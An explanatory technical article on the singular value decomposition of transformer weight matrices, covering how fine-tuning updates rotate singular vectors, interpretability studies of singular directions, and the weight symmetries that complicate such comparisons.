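# Singular value decomposition of neural network weights and how updates rotate singular vectors

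## Weight matrices, singular vectors and fine-tuning

A neural network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, large tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors and the strengths are its singular values.

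Researchers who study language models use the singular value decomposition of a model's weights in two ways. Some take a single trained model and investigate what its strongest singular directions respond to. Others compare a model before and after further training and measure how far these directions have turned. The second approach is attractive because further training changes millions of entries by tiny amounts, and an angle is a single number, while a list of all those changes would be too long to read. It is harder to tell whether the angle means anything, and doing so takes some linear algebra.

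### The matrices in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe each layer as "reading" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

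Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between tokens, through several heads that work in parallel. From a token's vector x each head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value the first one receives, and an output matrix W_O carries the resulting mixture back to the stream. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. Its first matrix expands the vector, typically to 4d numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each of those, and a second matrix brings the result back down to d. (Many recent models have a third, "gate" matrix beside the first.)

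A head is narrow, often 64 or 128 numbers wide, but the stored W_Q stacks all the heads of a layer together. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) treats the stack as a single matrix. Decomposing the whole stack gives directions that can mix several heads on the output side.

### Reading, scaling and writing

For a matrix W that maps x to y = Wx, the SVD is

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the uᵢ. The σᵢ are never negative and are listed by convention from largest to smallest; this list is called the spectrum. When W is applied to an input x, each term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ takes the component of x along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The right singular vectors vᵢ are therefore W's input directions, and the left singular vectors uᵢ are its output directions. In papers that put the input first and write y = xW, the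 left singular vectors are the input directions and the right singular vectors are the output directions.

The matrix with rows (12, 4) and (11, 12) has singular values 20 and 5. The first term of its SVD has input direction v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and output direction u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The second has input direction v₂ = (0.6, −0.8) and output direction u₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The input x = (1, 0) has overlap 0.8 with v₁, so the first term contributes 20 × 0.8 × u₁ = (9.6, 12.8). Its overlap with v₂ is 0.6, so the second contributes 5 × 0.6 × u₂ = (2.4, −1.8). The sum is (12, 11), the same result as multiplying the matrix by x directly.

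In a transformer, the side of the matrix decides which space a singular vector lives in:

| Matrix | Right singular vectors (read) lie in | Left singular vectors (written) lie in |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K | residual stream | query and key space of the heads |
| W_V | residual stream | value space of the heads |
| W_O | value space of the heads | residual stream |
| First feed-forward matrix | residual stream | hidden neurons |
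| Second feed-forward matrix | hidden neurons | residual stream |

From here on, "rotation" means the change in direction of singular vectors between two versions of a matrix. Textbooks often use the word differently, describing U and V as rotations of space.

### Size, rank and approximation

Two norms, or measures of a matrix's size, are common. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the greatest length W can give to an input of length one. In the example it is 20. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example it is √(400 + 25), or about 20.6.

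The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Hu and colleagues note that weight matrices typically have full rank, so in principle every singular direction contributes to the output. A product of weight matrices can have a much lower rank than its size allows. For an attention head of width 128, W_O W_V is a d × d matrix with rank at most 128.

The first k terms of the SVD sum to the closest matrix of rank k to the original, in both the Frobenius and spectral norms. (Eckart and Young proved the Frobenius version in 1936.) In the example, the first term is the matrix with rows (9.6, 7.2) and (12.8, 9.6). It differs from W by 5 in either norm and accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of W's squared Frobenius norm. Because the leading terms give the best approximation, people often call the leading singular vectors the important ones. But "closest" here counts all input directions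 equally, and a model's actual inputs are not spread evenly across them. A direction with a small singular value can matter a good deal if most inputs lie along it.

### What the decomposition leaves open

The SVD of a matrix is not quite unique. Flipping only one of u₁ and v₁ changes the sign of the product u₁v₁ᵀ, but flipping both leaves it unchanged, so a program may return either version of the pair.

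Equal singular values allow more choices of singular vectors. If both values in the example were 5, one could replace v₁ and v₂ with any other perpendicular unit pair in their plane, combine u₁ and u₂ with the same coefficients, and get exactly the same W. W therefore determines the plane, but the individual vectors computed within it depend on the software. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but near-ties are common and make the vectors very sensitive to small updates. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, warn in its manual that singular vectors are neither unique nor continuous in the matrix, and that different hardware and software may compute different ones.

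Researchers have to remove all these effects before interpreting a comparison. They usually report cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. If v₁ has also flipped sign, a cosine of −1 between the old and new u₁ represents no change.

Singular vectors can also rotate because of a symmetry in the transformer itself, rather than in the SVD. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before (leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that they fold into the neighbouring weights). Every singular vector on the residual side would turn, perhaps by a lot, while the singular values and the model's outputs stayed the same. Fine-tuning is very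 unlikely to do exactly this, but the possibility means that we can't infer a change in behaviour from rotated singular vectors alone, because a direction in one matrix matters only in relation to the matrices that read it or write it.

### How training changes a matrix

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. A gradient step computes G, the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to each entry of W, and replaces W with W − ηG, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The update ΔW is the total change in W over one or more steps.

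For a single input x the gradient has a very simple form, G = δxᵀ, as in the derivation in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). Here δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output y, an error signal that the chain rule passes back from later layers. A text of n tokens gives a sum of n such products, and so a gradient of rank at most n, as Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove. Each token therefore adds to W a piece of the same kind as an SVD term, one that reads x and writes −δ. These pieces need not be perpendicular to each other or line up with the singular vectors already there, and when they don't line up, the singular vectors generally turn. (Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient entry by entry. That can raise the rank, so the bound of n holds for the raw gradient and not necessarily for the step.)

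If the right output for x = (1, 0) in the earlier 2×2 example were (12, 12) instead of (12, 11), then with half the squared error as the loss, δ would be (0, −1), and a step with η = 1 would add 1 to the bottom-left entry. The new matrix, with rows (12, 4) and (12, 12), gets this input right. Its singular values are about 20.65 and 4.65. The vector v₁ has turned by about 1.1 degrees, and u₁ has turned by the same amount in the opposite direction. The step only raises the second output in proportion to the first input, but it changes both singular values and all four singular vectors. The angle of v₁ alone is not enough to recover the step.

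The fine-tuning procedures discussed here differ in where the error signal comes from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers written by someone else. It uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log-probability of each next token, but practitioners mask out the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each answer token then contributes its own δxᵀ, which raises the probability of that token.

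In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes the answers itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), by Lambert and others, introduced the name. It kept the objective of earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. The function might compare a final number with the known solution, or run unit tests on code, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The update is again a sum of gradients of token log-probabilities, but each is now multiplied by an advantage, which in the simplest case is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If 4 of 16 sampled answers pass, the average is 0.25, so tokens in the passing answers have an advantage of +0.75 and tokens in the others −0.25. If all 16 pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. For this reason, Lambert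 reports, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Most of the algorithms in use also apply clipping, which stops a token from contributing for that batch once its probability has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction.

SFT and RLVR build their updates from the same kind of outer product. They differ in whose text produces the x's and in the weights on the outer products, which can be negative in RLVR. If the two methods change the singular vectors differently, the cause must be these differences or more ordinary ones, such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

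Developers rarely use either procedure alone. The Tulu 3 recipe starts with SFT on about a million examples, followed by training on about a million preference pairs and then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek alternated supervised and reinforcement stages to train R1, and by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. The difference between a published base model and its finished version combines the effects of all these stages, so attributing a rotation to one procedure requires checkpoints from just before and just after it.

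Fine-tuning methods also differ in which parameters they train. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of W change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that ΔW = (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scaling constant. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has rank at most r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA with r = 16 adjusts about 131,000. B starts at zero and A starts random, so only B has a nonzero gradient at the first step, and the first update acts only on the part of the input that lies in the span of A's r random rows.

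Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA, despite its low-rank updates, matched full fine-tuning on small and medium SFT datasets when given a learning rate about ten times higher, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. This held when LoRA was applied to the feed-forward matrices as well as attention; adapting attention alone, as Hu and colleagues did, gave worse results. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The paper argues that this training supplies little information relative to the adapter's size. Each sampled answer yields roughly one bit, pass or fail, so 10,000 problems with 32 samples each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, the model used, has 3 million parameters.

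*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of models fine-tuned with each method to those of the original model, and found clearly different patterns even though the two methods had reached nearly the same accuracy on the task. The singular vectors therefore carry some information that the task score does not. It is much less clear what a researcher can learn from their rotation about why a model behaves differently after training. Almost any update rotates singular vectors, including a random one from which the model learns nothing, and the 2×2 example shows that a single angle can be a poor measure of even a very simple learned change.

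## What singular vectors reveal about a trained network

We can learn something about a model from the rotation of a singular vector only if the vector had a meaning before it rotated. Many interpretability researchers think singular vectors do have meanings, and read each term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ of a trained matrix as a small learned rule that writes uᵢ with strength σᵢ to the extent that the input contains vᵢ.

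Linear algebra doesn't guarantee that singular vectors are meaningful. A matrix W can be split in infinitely many ways into rules that each map one input direction to one output direction, and every split adds up to W. One way is to take W column by column, since each column is the output for one input coordinate. The SVD differs from the other splits in that its input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are its output directions. Calling singular vectors meaningful therefore means claiming that training stores rules with this property, at least approximately.

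### Singular vectors as lists of tokens

The easiest way to inspect a direction in the residual stream is to turn it into words. A transformer's final matrix, the unembedding W_U, converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W_U by any other vector of the same width also gives one score per token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this vocabulary projection. Its best-known form is the "logit lens" of 2020.

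In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied the method to singular vectors. They decomposed the value-output products and both feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 models, took the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, and listed their top tokens. They read both ends of each direction because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. One head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium had one direction for writing, two for recordings and one for social media. Another head in that layer had a direction with fire words at one end and ice words at the other. The leading singular vector was usually uninteresting and only ranked common words against rare ones. Brown, who had done similar work on the image classifier VGG-16, also found the top direction systematically less interpretable. In VGG-16 it often encoded something like a fur texture.

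Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, the top 40 from the first feed-forward matrix in each of 24 layers. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. About 70–80% of directions in the later layers met this standard, but most in the first few layers did not. They then had GPT-3 propose a theme for the top 30 directions in three sizes of GPT-2, used a second prompt to check the proposal, and again found about 70–80% interpretable. In the hand labelling, directions became less interpretable as their singular values got smaller, but the automatic labelling showed no such decline. They found no themes in random matrices.

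They also deleted single terms. Without the fire term, the model gave "fire" a much lower probability after a prompt that called for it, and deleting other terms had less effect. But deleting one term rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

One commenter objected that the SVD of a plain table of word counts per document also produces themed word lists, so a themed list might only reflect which words occur together in text. Another noted that when singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their singular vectors into one another. A third noted that the number of singular vectors with nonzero singular values can't exceed the matrix's rank, even if the model uses more concepts than that.

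Interpreting a direction by its token list also assumes that adding the direction to the residual stream will raise the logits of those tokens, which is only safe if later layers leave the direction alone. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They took output directions from SVDs of blocks of columns, added them to the stream, and compared the change in the logits with the projection. For the second feed-forward matrix, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and about 0.91 in the last layer. The early-layer vectors that scored poorly in Millidge and Black's work may therefore be meaningful in ways that vocabulary projection doesn't show.

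The unembedding matrix doesn't have this problem because no layers come after it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes this matrix. The matrix's left singular vectors are already lists of token scores, so they can be read without projecting them or running the model.

Another way to label a direction is to collect the texts that activate it. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the top three query, key and value directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. A language model described each direction, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted which further texts would activate it. One head in layer 11 had a query direction labelled as festivals and a matching key direction labelled as months, holidays and seasonal events. These scored 0.96 and 1.00, where random guessing gets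 0.143, but many other singular vectors scored zero. Cho and colleagues do not count the high scores as evidence, because earlier work had shown that the same procedure gives plausible labels to random directions. They give more weight to the finding that setting that pair's singular value to zero damaged the attention between "pumpkin" and "Halloween".

### Switching directions on and off

We can also use interventions to find how many directions a task needs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) took the SVD of each head's query-key and value-output products in GPT-2 Small and of each layer's two feed-forward matrices. They gave each singular value a multiplier between 0 and 1 and trained only these multipliers. The loss rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalised the sum of the multipliers, which pushed most of them towards zero. Except in the query-key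 products, they replaced whatever share of the signal the multipliers removed with signal from a corrupted prompt, so later layers still received something like their usual input.

In the first of three tasks, indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives a drink to someone, and it must supply the name "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes a date range with a later year, and in the pronoun task, it picks "he" or "she" to match a name.

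| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match with full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is impressive. The greater-than result is much weaker, but many years are acceptable answers on that task, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

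Within one head known to matter for the indirect object task, individual directions seemed to have different functions. The leading direction responded almost entirely to the first token of the sequence. On the seventh, names scored about +3.5 and action words about −4.4. The 28th responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values reproduced the model's predictions substantially worse than keeping the learned selection.

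Ahmad and colleagues also reversed the model's choice of pronoun by replacing the signal along a few gender directions with its average for the opposite gender. The reversal became nearly complete only when they also multiplied the singular values, by 20 in one set of results. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their normal strength.

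*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which Xue and Andrzejak presented at the ICML conference in 2026, makes a similar case for feed-forward layers. The method pairs a singular vector that detects an input pattern with an "effector" vector that carries the output, and scores each pair by its direct contribution to the prediction. On the GPT-2 family, it had the advantage of finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to express activations as combinations of a few directions). Every exact decomposition of a matrix is faithful to the original weights, so that fidelity, which Xue and Andrzejak also emphasize, is not a reason to prefer singular vectors.

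A sparse mask over singular directions has the same limitation, since an optimiser might find an equally sparse mask over another decomposition. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) comes closer to providing a control. The score a head gives to a pair of tokens x and z is a sum of terms σₖ(uₖ·x)(vₖ·z), one for each singular pair of the product W_QᵀW_K. If singular vectors match the features a head responds to, a few terms should supply most of the score. In Pythia-160M, a small model with published training checkpoints, the scores of heads known to handle indirect objects became concentrated in a few terms during training. The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated U and V but kept the singular values.

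So the concentration doesn't come from the rank or the spectrum. The comparison shows that the trained directions fit the tokens the head receives. But because the rotated matrix is a different matrix, the comparison doesn't test whether another way of splitting the trained matrix into terms would fit them even better. Franco and colleagues also report that one to four terms usually suffice to reach the head's full relative score. This count is lenient because terms can be negative, so a few large positive terms can reach the total while many others cancel out.

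### A baseline from random matrices

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for differences between a weight matrix's spectrum and the spectrum it would have if training had done nothing, without examining words or tasks.

Networks start with random weights. Take an m × n matrix with m ≤ n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. When the matrix is large, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. They fill the range from ν₋ = s(√n − √m) to ν₊ = s(√n + √m), with density

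P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν)

The first feed-forward matrix in BERT, an older language model, maps 768 numbers to 3,072. If its entries were independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values would lie between about 27.7s and 83.1s. For a square matrix, the range starts at about zero. Staats and colleagues estimated s from each trained matrix and treated singular values outside the random range as signs of learning.

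In BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, query matrices had many singular values above the range expected of a random matrix, ν₋ to ν₊, while attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it. Some feed-forward matrices had values both above and below it. A value above ν₊ means that W amplifies an input direction more than a random matrix would, and a value below ν₋ means that W suppresses one more. A square matrix can't have values below the range, because the range for a random square matrix starts at zero.

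The singular vectors outside the range also aligned with directions along which the data vary. Staats and colleagues compared each right singular vector with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which are the perpendicular axes along which the inputs vary, and found the best match. In one BERT layer, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped in between. The best match between a random direction and 768 perpendicular axes would be about 0.12, so chance doesn't explain the alignment. However, neither an axis of variance nor a singular vector need correspond to a single concept.

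One experiment tested whether the outlying singular values mattered by dividing each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and deleting one group at a time from every matrix of a given type in Pythia. Deleting the largest values raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) the most. In the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting groups from the middle.

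A matrix can hold learned information even when its spectrum lies inside the random range, because the law concerns only singular values. Replacing U and V with any other orthogonal matrices, including ones chosen to store specific information, would leave the spectrum unchanged. In an appendix to the same paper, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one in a "lazy" regime where the weights stay very close to their random starting values. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values hardly affected the ordinary network but significantly reduced the accuracy of the lazy one.

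Their experiment on fine-tuning is harder to interpret. When they deleted the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned the model on yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the usual variation between runs. When they fine-tuned first and deleted afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values. But training could repair the damage only when it came after the deletion, which might explain some or all of the difference.

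### Features that are not perpendicular

Interpretability researchers call a direction a "feature" if it represents some property of the input. A model may have more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then can't all be perpendicular to each other, whereas the singular vectors on each side of a matrix always are.

Suppose a matrix contains two rules of strength 1. One reads f₁ and writes g₁, and the other reads f₂ and writes g₂. The outputs are perpendicular, but the inputs are 60 degrees apart. The matrix has singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71, and neither rule matches a pair of singular vectors. The input vector v₁ lies halfway between f₁ and f₂, while v₂ points along f₁ − f₂. The corresponding output vectors point along g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂. Projecting the second output vector into the vocabulary would put the tokens for g₁ at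 one end and those for g₂ at the other. The fire-and-ice direction in GPT-2 might reflect a real opposition in the model, or it might come from two separately stored rules for related concepts.

If the first rule is ten times as strong as the second, v₁ comes within 0.3 degrees of f₁. But v₂ has to be perpendicular to v₁, so it ends up about 30 degrees from f₂. Singular vectors therefore match a dominant rule closely, but are less accurate for weaker rules that overlap with it.

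Training might avoid the difficulty by making the features a head uses perpendicular to the others. Franco and colleagues tested this in a toy model that learns its features and the weights of one attention head at the same time. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no head, the features formed ten opposite pairs. The researchers then added a head and trained it to respond when one particular feature was in the query token and another in the key token. These two features became perpendicular to all the rest, and the head's leading singular vectors lined up with them. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, all 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors.

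They also proved part of this. If the features are fixed and spread evenly in all directions, and only one pair matters to the head, the trained head's top singular vectors match that pair exactly. If the spread is uneven but the overlaps between features are small enough, the match is approximate.

This is a good reason to expect alignment in a head with a few well-defined functions, but it is weaker evidence for alignment in a full model. The toy model had only one head, and each relevant feature had one partner. In a real model, hundreds of heads and feed-forward layers use the same residual stream, and they may need different sets of features to be perpendicular. Even in the toy model, some relevant features had to share dimensions once they outnumbered the head's dimensions.

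Another option is to drop the requirement that components be perpendicular. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trains a decomposition of a network's parameters into simple components that preserve the network's behaviour when many of them are removed, even if an adversary chooses which ones. This directly tests whether the pieces work independently, but it requires an optimisation run, whereas the SVD is a standard calculation.

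### Strong directions and frequently used directions

A singular value measures only how much W amplifies a direction, and a direction with a small singular value can still matter if most inputs lie along it. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance C, term i of the SVD contributes σᵢ² · vᵢᵀCvᵢ to the average squared length of the output. The second factor is the variance of the inputs along vᵢ, which can't be computed from W alone.

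In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the singular values are 20 and 5. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along v₁ and 10 along v₂, the typical contributions to the output are 20 × 1 = 20 and 5 × 10 = 50, so the direction with the smaller singular value produces most of the output.

Taking the SVD of WC^(1/2) instead of W accounts for this, and the leading terms then give the best low-rank approximation for the inputs the layer receives. The weighting can change the directions as well as their order. If only the first coordinate of the input varies, the same matrix's output varies only along its first column, (12, 11), which is 10.6 degrees away from u₁. This difference comes entirely from the data, so a layer's weighted SVD can rotate even when fine-tuning changes only the layers before it.

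Manvi and Tajreen tried to judge singular vectors by how much a layer uses them, but their score can mislead. For each output direction, they measured the share of the layer's actual output energy that lay along it. In the second feed-forward matrix of layer 6, directions from blocks of columns averaged 0.107, while those of the whole matrix averaged only 0.016. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1, and with the 36 directions that the paper's default settings give, their average can't exceed 0.028. Directions from different blocks may overlap and count the same energy repeatedly, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

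Outputs of equal length can differ in importance, which weighting by the inputs doesn't take into account. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, showed this for ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced the final hidden state's component along them with its average. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random subspaces. The changes along the small singular directions moved the logits less than the random ones, because the unembedding amplifies those directions least, but they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average.

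The reason is that logit distance counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs involve tokens with almost no chance of coming next. Each pair's effect on the prediction is roughly proportional to the product of the two tokens' probabilities. If "cup" and "glass" are the plausible continuations, the prediction depends almost entirely on the gap between their logits. Xu found that the smallest singular directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. But the total change in prediction was larger than for random directions in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and over most of the spectrum the effect per unit of logit distance stayed within about a factor of two of random.

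Xu then removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's directions. In every model and at all three percentages, removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random ones. A truncation that accounted for the variance of the hidden states raised the loss far less. In most models it even outperformed ranking singular directions by their expected effect on the prediction, though it had the advantage of not being restricted to singular directions.

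A finding that the top k singular vectors barely moved applies only to the directions of highest gain. The model may depend just as much on directions with smaller singular values.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

A transformer's weights contain some arbitrary choices. An attention head compares a query W_Q x with a key W_K z by taking their dot product, xᵀW_QᵀW_K z. Let R be any invertible matrix of the head's width, and replace W_Q with RW_Q and W_K with R⁻ᵀW_K (the inverse transpose). The new score is

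xᵀW_QᵀRᵀR⁻ᵀW_K z = xᵀW_QᵀW_K z

so every score is the same as before. (A query or key bias has to change along with its matrix.)

If R is orthogonal, only the output directions of W_Q rotate, while its singular values and input directions stay the same. Other choices of R can change the singular values and both sets of singular vectors. Suppose W_Q is the 2 × 2 matrix from the earlier example, and R doubles the first query coordinate while the first key coordinate is halved to compensate. The leading singular value of W_Q rises from 20 to 29.3 and v₁ rotates by 10.4 degrees, but the head's behavior does not change.

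Similarly, replacing W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_OS⁻¹, for any invertible S, leaves W_OW_V unchanged. The products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V of each head are therefore safer to decompose than the four separate matrices, and Ahmad, Franco, Cho and their colleagues all decompose the products. Another solution is to use whole subspaces instead of single vectors, because the subspace that W_Q reads from is the same for every R. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects the unembedding onto the whole subspace associated with a head.

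Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which complicates the query-key product. Before taking the dot product, the model rotates each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. For two tokens δ positions apart, the score becomes xᵀW_QᵀΘ_δW_K z, where Θ_δ is a block-diagonal matrix of 2 × 2 rotations. R now leaves the scores unchanged at every distance only if it commutes with every Θ_δ, which restricts it to a rotation and a rescaling within each coordinate pair. In a head of width 128, this leaves R with 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. Rescaling alone can still turn the input directions of W_Q.

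With rotary encoding there is also no single query-key matrix. Each distance δ has its own product W_QᵀΘ_δW_K, and W_QᵀW_K is the one for a token attending to itself. Cho and colleagues decompose W_QᵀW_K in Llama, which uses rotary encoding, so their query and key directions describe the score at distance zero and may be a poor guide to it further away. Rotary encoding doesn't touch the values, so S can still be any invertible matrix. (In models where several heads share keys and values, those heads also have to share R and S.)

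Feed-forward layers allow fewer changes to their matrices that preserve the layer's output, because a nonlinear function sits between the matrices. One can always reorder the hidden neurons, which permutes the entries of some singular vectors. In layers with a gate, one can also multiply a row of the ungated input matrix by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of the output matrix by the same number. This rescaling changes the singular values and vectors of both matrices.

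Normalisation is another source of ambiguity. After the rescaling step, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ, so the effective matrix of the next layer is W·diag(γ). Moving the gains into W and setting them to 1 changes the SVD of the stored matrix but not the function the model computes. The algebra is the same as for weighting by a covariance matrix, with γ in place of the standard deviations. When several matrices take the same normalised input, as W_Q, W_K and W_V do, the gains have to go into all of them. Xu folds the gains into the unembedding before decomposing it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies the value-output products of the image-and-text model CLIP, describes in its supplement how to fold layer normalisation into the attention weights.

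Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so it won't introduce an arbitrary R all at once. A plain gradient step has no component along changes that leave the loss the same, but Adam's rescaling of the gradient can introduce one. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can also shift the balance between W_Q and W_K. The resulting drift is probably small over a short run, but it would appear as rotation in W_Q or W_K taken alone. Comparing the products W_QᵀΘ_δW_K would exclude it.

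## How a small update turns singular vectors

The same algebra describes how singular vectors rotate in a stored weight matrix and in a product such as W_OW_V. How far a vector turns depends on which of the old directions the update connects and on how close together their singular values are. This spacing is easy to overlook because it is a property of the matrix before the update.

### The first-order change

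Take the singular vectors of the original W and express the update in terms of them. For every pair of indices, let

eᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ ΔW vⱼ

The entry eᵢⱼ is how much the update adds to the output along uᵢ when the input is vⱼ. In the original matrix W, vⱼ produces output only along uⱼ. The diagonal entries eⱼⱼ therefore strengthen or weaken terms that W already had, while the off-diagonal entries connect the input of one term to the output of another.

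Suppose for now that W is square. Write the new singular vectors as

uⱼ′ = uⱼ + a uᵢ + …  and  vⱼ′ = vⱼ + b vᵢ + …

where a and b are small and the dots stand for similar contributions from the other indices. For a small turn, a and b are angles in radians. A singular pair has to satisfy two equations, (W + ΔW)vⱼ′ = σⱼ′uⱼ′ and (W + ΔW)ᵀuⱼ′ = σⱼ′vⱼ′. Taking the component of the first along uᵢ and of the second along vᵢ, and dropping every product of two small quantities, leaves

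σᵢb + eᵢⱼ = σⱼa
σᵢa + eⱼᵢ = σⱼb

Adding these and subtracting them gives

a + b = (eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ) / (σⱼ − σᵢ)
a − b = (eᵢⱼ − eⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

The component of the first equation along uⱼ gives the shift in the singular value, which is just eⱼⱼ.

Solving for a alone gives (σⱼeᵢⱼ + σᵢeⱼᵢ)/(σⱼ² − σᵢ²), and b is the same with eᵢⱼ and eⱼᵢ exchanged. Okša (2007), in *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors*, pointed out that a standard textbook by G. W. Stewart mistakenly had minus signs in these numerators. Minus signs would swap the two denominators above and reverse the conclusions below.

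We can test the formulas on the earlier gradient step, which added 1 to the bottom-left entry of a matrix with singular values 20 and 5. This update has e₁₁ = 0.64, e₂₂ = −0.36, e₁₂ = 0.48 and e₂₁ = −0.48. The formulas predict new singular values of 20.64 and 4.64, and the true ones are 20.65 and 4.65. The off-diagonal terms cancel in a + b and give −0.96/25 in a − b, so u₁ and v₁ each turn by 0.0192 radians, or 1.1 degrees, in opposite directions, as before.

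If every off-diagonal eᵢⱼ is zero, no vector turns. For example, *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) notes that multiplying W by a constant rescales the whole spectrum without turning the vectors. Weight decay on its own does the same. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 4,096 diagonal entries eⱼⱼ and nearly 16.8 million off-diagonal ones. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) shows that, to first order, changing the singular vectors alone can produce all the off-diagonal entries. A small update with no preferred direction therefore puts, on average, 1/4,096 of its squared Frobenius norm into changing the singular values and the rest into turning the vectors.

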